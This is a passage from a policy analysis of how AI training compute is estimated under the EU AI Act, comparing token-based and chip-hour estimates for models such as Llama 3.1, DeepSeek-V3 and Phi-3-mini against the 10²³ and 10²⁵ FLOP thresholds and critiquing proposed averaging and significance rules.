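### How much depends on the 10²³ threshold

Even with these estimates corrected, the threshold of 10²³ FLOP is still a fair lower limit for small models trained on a great deal of data. The five models without a hardware-based figure here, which the Commission estimated from tokens, range from 1.3 to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. But the estimates are least reliable for B and H, the two models that the Commission lists with one billion parameters. By the shortcut, a model of that size needs almost 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as many as Meta used.

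Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft proposed a threshold of 10²². The Commission raised it after dropping several models below 10²³ from its examples, because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research. At 10²², the choice of method would not have changed which side of the threshold Phi-3-mini or Llama 3.2 1B fell on. The higher threshold exempts more small developers, but it is much closer to these models' compute totals.

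Many other models may be in a similar position. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a news report on the guidelines, cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above 10²³ and another 126 that might exceed it.

A wrong estimate at 10²³ has milder consequences than one at 10²⁵, because the duties are lighter and the Commission uses compute only as an indicator, alongside the type of output and what the model can do. For example, the first release of Phi-3-mini was below 10²³, but Microsoft reported that it rivalled GPT-3.5, with results in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. There is a good case for treating it as general-purpose anyway, under the exception for unusually versatile models.

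Under recital 98 of the Act, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as displaying significant generality. Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.2 1B both fit that description, whichever formula their developers use to estimate training compute.

For image models, the type of output matters more. Stable Diffusion 2 meets the output condition because it generates images from text, but the Commission considers such models typically narrower than language models, so training compute below 10²³ FLOP is more likely to keep it out of scope. Stability AI also released versions that only enlarge images or fill in missing parts. In its examples, the Commission treats models limited to either task as too narrow to be general-purpose, even if they were trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

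## What the cases share, and which rules would narrow the spread

For each model, the table gives the lowest and highest training compute that an outsider can defend from everything its developer has published:

| Model | Lowest (FLOP) | Highest (FLOP) | Spread | Threshold inside the range | Main cause of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.79 × 10²⁵ | 4.72 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 | None | Chip hours or tokens |
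| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.70 × 10²⁴ | 1.17 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 | 10²⁵ | Attention, multi-token-prediction layer |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 | None | Attention, long-context stage |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 | None | Attention, chip hours or tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.29 × 10²⁴ | 4.51 × 10²⁴ | 1.37 | None | Attention |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 | None | Passes through the teacher model |
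| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.6 × 10²² | 7.9 × 10²³ | 12 | 10²³ | Inherited weights |
| Phi-3-mini, first release | 7.5 × 10²² | 9.1 × 10²² | 1.2 | None | Attention |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 9.2 × 10²¹ | 2.2 | None | Passes through frozen encoders |

For six of the nine models, the highest estimate is less than 1.4 times the lowest, and most of the disagreement is about how to count attention. For the other three, the highest is 2.2 to 12 times the lowest, because it is unclear which work belongs in the total. More precise measurement would therefore do little to narrow the widest spreads.

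The lowest figure for Llama 3.2 1B leaves out the passes through its teacher models, which probably count as training compute. Adding them at 30% utilisation raises the figure to 1.6 × 10²³, which puts the whole range above the threshold.

### What an assumed utilisation does to the spread

These ranges leave out estimates that combine chip hours with an assumed utilisation of 50%, because the other disclosures contradict them. A reader who has only the hours can't know that. The size of the resulting error follows from one ratio:

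estimate at 50% ÷ operation count = 0.5 ÷ Ū

Here Ū is the average utilisation that the operation count implies over all the reported hours. DeepSeek published no chip hours for V4-Pro, which leaves eight models:

| Model | Ū | Estimate at 50% (FLOP) | Ratio to the operation count | Threshold between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35% | 5.49 × 10²⁵ | 1.45 | None |
| Apertus 70B | 29% | 1.07 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 | 10²⁵ |
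| Llama 3.1 70B | 25% | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 | 10²⁵ |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 1.53 × 10²³ | 2.0 | 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit peak | 17% | 9.93 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 8-bit peak | 13% | 8.48 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 | None |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 6.59 × 10²³ | 9.9 | 10²³ |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4% | 1.08 × 10²³ | 12 | 10²³ |

The operation count is 6ND for every model except Stable Diffusion 2, whose count includes the encoders. In five of the eight cases, the model's operation count is below a threshold, but the estimate based on assumed utilisation is above it.

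DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 3.0 is the product of 1.5, from using chip hours at 50% instead of tokens, and 2.0, from using the 8-bit peak speed instead of the 16-bit one. The 1.5 splits further:

3.0 ≈ 1.18 × 1.28 × 2.0

The factor of 1.18 accounts for operations that the shortcut leaves out, mostly attention. The factor of 1.28 comes from replacing the disclosed utilisation of 38.9% with 50%. Only the factor of 1.18 reflects work the chips performed. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from an assumption about their speed.

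### The comparison of 23 models

Erben and colleagues tested how well the two methods agree in general. They took 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough for both methods, and estimated each model's training compute from its hardware and again from its parameters. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and a regression gave an R² of 0.897. They conclude that the methods give similar results when all the inputs are available.

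The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures agreement across models of very different sizes. If the regression used logarithms and the models' totals had a standard deviation of one power of ten, an R² of 0.897 would still leave a typical error of a factor of 2.1. Although small compared with the range of the data, an error of that size could put a model near a threshold on the wrong side of it.

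Llama 3.1 405B, Apertus 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3-mini all have ratios within one standard deviation of the study's average. But for three of these four models, a threshold lies between the two estimates, so a regulator could find that the methods agree about as closely as usual and still not know which duties apply.

The ratios for the other four models are between 2.4 and 15 standard deviations above the average. Those for DeepSeek-V3 and Maverick are that high because the calculation combines the 8-bit peak with a utilisation that 8-bit training doesn't reach. For Llama 3.2 1B and Stable Diffusion 2, the hours probably include a lot of time not spent on productive training.

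The study's selection also favours agreement, because a disclosed utilisation is usually calculated from an operation count. Eight models with known complications can't show how common large gaps are, but they show that an average of 1.4 is a poor guide to any one model.

Epoch AI labels each estimate in its database by how uncertain it is. "Confident" means the true value has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the estimate. The factor is 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". The label describes whichever is least certain of training compute, parameters and data set size.

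An estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP labelled "confident" therefore means the true value could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵. That is a ninefold range, compared with a factor of 1.86 under the Commission's 30% margin, so an estimate with the database's best label can still be too uncertain for the legal test.

Epoch AI generally counts an estimate as confident even if the utilisation is a guess, because it expects language models to reach 30% to 50%. Only Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 averaged that much over all their reported hours, and DeepSeek-V3 did so only when measured against the 16-bit peak. For Llama 3.2 1B, assuming 30% to 50% utilisation gives 4.0 to 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is six to ten times the shortcut's figure and well beyond a factor of 3.

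### Averaging the two methods

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that the average of the two determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. The study recommends the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two estimates) in its main text, but its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the estimates differ. The two means are only about 1% apart when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, but for Llama 3.2 1B the geometric mean is 73% higher than the harmonic mean.

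The table applies the geometric mean to the shortcut's figure and the estimate at 50% utilisation, with the 8-bit peak for DeepSeek-V3:

| Model | Geometric mean (FLOP) | Best count (FLOP) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 11% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 22% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.07 × 10²³ | 8.3 × 10²² | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 31% |
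| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, own training | 2.1 × 10²³ | 6.6 × 10²² | 215% |

Averaging moves Phi-3-mini above the 10²³ threshold, although every count from its architecture is below it. The harmonic mean also puts it above, at 1.01 × 10²³. For the first five models, the shortcut alone is 7% to 17% below the best count, which is closer than the average is.

The average keeps part of the error in the worse estimate. If one estimate is right and the other is too high by a factor of *r*, their geometric mean is too high by √*r*. The study's case for averaging is that it reduces the typical difference from 1.4 to 1.18, but 1.18 is √1.4, the factor between the average and either estimate. That factor would be the same whichever estimate was right, so it doesn't show that the average is more accurate.

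Statisticians usually weight each estimate in inverse proportion to its squared error. Suppose the token-based count is accurate to about 10%, while the utilisation could be anywhere between 20% and 60%. The hardware estimate would then get a weight of about 9% instead of 50%. With these weights, the average for Phi-3-mini is 8.0 × 10²² FLOP, back under the threshold, and the average for Llama 3.1 70B is 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

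Requiring both estimates is still useful, because a large gap points to a wrong input or to work missing from one of the counts. Under the study's proposal, a gap of more than a factor of 10 would count as evidence of non-compliance. Of the eight models with chip hours, only Stable Diffusion 2 has a gap above that limit, and the gap for Llama 3.2 1B is just under it.

Six of the eight cases would exceed a limit of 1.86, the largest ratio possible between two estimates that are both within the Commission's margin. A developer that exceeds the limit should only have to explain the gap, since all six gaps probably have innocent explanations. Developers that use their own measured utilisation would rarely exceed the limit.

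### Leaving out small items

Erben and colleagues also propose a significance rule. A developer would not have to track in detail any operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asked for them. They rounded this limit up from the 18% that remained after averaging.

The rule works well for minor techniques. One example from the study is Tülu 405B, which the research institute Ai2 fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 405B. Its preference training took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original model's training compute. Precise records of that work would not change the model's status under any rule. Developers would still have to count large items, such as the teachers' passes for Llama 3.2 1B. At 30% utilisation, those passes account for 58% of the total when added to the model's own training compute.

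The rule fails for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The highest defensible figure is 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the items the shortcut leaves out make up 17% of it. If DeepSeek could drop those items from the total as well as from its detailed records, it would report 9.7 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold of 10²⁵. A 20% allowance effectively raises that threshold to 1.25 × 10²⁵, or to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ if a developer could also use the full 30% margin.

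A 20% difference in estimated compute can change whether a model exceeds a legal threshold, since a model can be only 3% below it. The study defends its 20% on the grounds that compute thresholds distinguish between orders of magnitude, which is a good reason not to worry about 20% when deciding where to set a threshold, but not when applying one.

A better rule would let developers ignore small items only if together they could not raise the total above the next threshold. Meta could then leave out fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B, while DeepSeek would have to count nearly everything for V4-Pro. Developers would need a rough upper limit for each item, but precise records only when the total was close to a threshold.

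### Publishing the training speed

The gaps caused by assumed utilisation would mostly disappear if developers reported how many tokens each chip processed per second, averaged over the same hours they report. For Apertus 70B, a measured speed reduced the spread from 1.7 to 1.1.

The same calculation works for DeepSeek-V3. Its engineers measured a speed of about 1,540 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, the pre-training chip-hours give 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the calculation doesn't require choosing between the chip's 8-bit and 16-bit peak speeds.

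For Llama 3.2 1B, the training speed in tokens per second would show how much of the reported time was spent on training. If the chips ran at 33% utilisation, as the comparison with Llama 3.2 3B suggests, each would process about 44,000 tokens per second. Training on nine trillion tokens would then take about 57,000 of the reported 370,000 chip-hours.

Records from outside the company can't replace this disclosure. Erben and colleagues suggest checking a developer's figures against energy use or data from cloud providers. These records can confirm how long the chips were in use, but they don't directly show how many useful operations the chips performed.

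Developers have a reason to object to publishing training speed, because multiplying it by training hours gives the number of training tokens, which many of them treat as a trade secret. They could report the speed only to the AI Office, but then outsiders would learn nothing new.

### Itemised accounts

Even with a measured speed, estimates can differ in what they count towards the total. A developer could address this by reporting compute separately for pre-training, fine-tuning, synthetic data, teacher-model passes and inherited weights, along with the method used for each figure.

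For Maverick, such an account would list the model's own training, the separate passes through its teacher and the passes it shared with the teacher's training. The Commission could then apply its own reading of the rules to decide whether the shared passes count, rather than leave that decision to Meta, which benefits from a low total. Outsiders would also learn how many tokens the separate passes covered, the unknown behind most of the 3.8-fold spread in the model's estimates.

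Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, gives a further reason for separate lines. It argues that adding up pre-training and post-training compute misses distillation, synthetic data and reward models, all of which can take substantial compute. For example, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. Epoch AI leaves such work out of its database, so its figure for a model like phi-4 can be well below the European total.

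The article also points out that some training improves a model far more per operation than other training. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training behind o1-high took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. That estimate is uncertain, since OpenAI hasn't published the figures or confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o. If it is roughly right, the most important part of a model's training can be one of the smallest in compute, and both a single total and a 20% rule would hide it.

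Developers have disputed that they can itemise the compute used to generate synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop this item. It argued that only part of a generated data set is likely to end up in the final training mixture, and that isolating the compute for that part is technically infeasible.

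The final European rules address part of this objection. A developer counts discarded samples too, so it doesn't need to trace which ones it kept, and it can record the compute when it generates the data. The objection is stronger for synthetic text that a developer buys, because the supplier may not disclose how much compute it used. Erben and colleagues warn against treating purchased data differently from data that a developer generates itself. An account could list the compute for purchased text as unknown, which is more informative than a total that omits it without saying so.

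### A smaller margin after training

None of these measures would narrow the reporting band, which is wider than the outside band for six of the nine models in the first table.

The European Commission (2025) justifies the 30% margin by saying that early estimates are imprecise, but this reason applies mainly at the planning stage. Erben and colleagues expect developers to have high-confidence estimates only in the last two weeks before pre-training starts, and complete certainty only once pre-training has finished. The Commission could therefore keep the 30% margin for early notifications and return to its draft's 5% for finished models.

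With a 5% margin, reports of the same total could differ by at most a factor of 1.1. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's true total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the lowest permissible report would be 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The margin could affect whether a model is reported above or below the threshold only if its true total is between 9.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.05 × 10²⁵. Today that range is 7 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵.

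The study notes that driver settings, software optimisations and the chips' instruction sets all affect the final count, so both methods give only approximations. This is an argument against such a small margin, but these details mainly change what the chips execute. They don't affect a count that multiplies the operations in the model's architecture by the number of tokens, both of which the developer knows. A 5% margin would be harder to meet for a long reinforcement learning run, where the length of the generated answers varies, or for work on another company's hardware.

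### One method or several

The industry argues that developers should choose the method. The Frontier Model Forum recommends fitting the approach to the context, starting with a rough hardware estimate and making a more precise count where the result warrants it. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* says that no standardised method exists yet and asks the Commission to accept robust estimates while standards develop, provided that companies can explain how they made them.

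No single formula fits all training. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP searching possible continuations to choose each move, and about 10¹¹ FLOP training on that move. A formula that counts only training passes would miss more than 99% of this compute, while a hardware estimate would include it. The 6ND shortcut also doesn't work for Stable Diffusion 2, which reuses the same parameters across different parts of an image.

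These examples show that different kinds of training need different methods, but not that a developer should be free to choose when two methods both fit. A regulator could prescribe an operation count for training on text and a hardware estimate with measured utilisation for search or self-play.

The case against flexibility is that a company near a threshold can choose whichever method keeps it below. Erben and colleagues name under-reporting as one of two main compliance problems, and warn that any fixed definition encourages designs that comply on paper while avoiding its purpose. That second problem would remain even if 6ND were compulsory, because a developer could train on very long texts, where attention takes much of the compute but adds nothing to the 6ND total.

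For most of these models, choosing the lower method would cause only a modest undercount. Where public data include both tokens and chip hours, the lower figure is usually more accurate. The shortcut is about 12% too low for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 17% too low for DeepSeek-V3, whereas leaving out teacher passes or inherited weights can lower a total by a factor of 4 or 12. The critics are right that flexibility invites undercounting, but choosing what to include can cause larger undercounts than choosing a formula.

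Requiring one simple method would make estimates consistent but not necessarily correct. The 6ND formula would put DeepSeek-V4-Pro below the European threshold, although its total training compute is probably above it. Calculating from chip hours at a fixed 50% utilization would put Llama 3.1 70B and Apertus 70B above the threshold, although both belong below it.

Requiring a layer-by-layer count for text models would narrow the range of estimates more if the rule also specified how to count attention. If the rule counted only the relevant pairs of tokens, at the document lengths actually used, DeepSeek would have one figure for V4-Pro's pre-training compute. Outsiders would still have a range, because DeepSeek hasn't published those lengths.

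Such a rule could apply after the Forum's rough first estimate from chip hours at peak speed, so that small projects could skip the full count. All eight models with published chip hours would still need the full count, the three small ones because of the 10²³ threshold and the other five because of the 10²⁵ threshold.

Both the lobby submission and the external study recommend raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ instead. No range in the first table reaches that figure, so the change would put DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly below the threshold without narrowing the spread of its estimates. The same disputes would then arise over larger models, and developers of the largest models often disclose less. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, for instance, relies on second-hand reports of training time and hardware, and Epoch cites it as an example of a speculative estimate.

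Changing the threshold requires a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The counting rules are easier to change because they are in guidelines that the European Commission can amend or withdraw itself. The Commission has committed to reviewing them when experience from providers or enforcement makes that necessary, and says the list of excluded compute may change as technology evolves.
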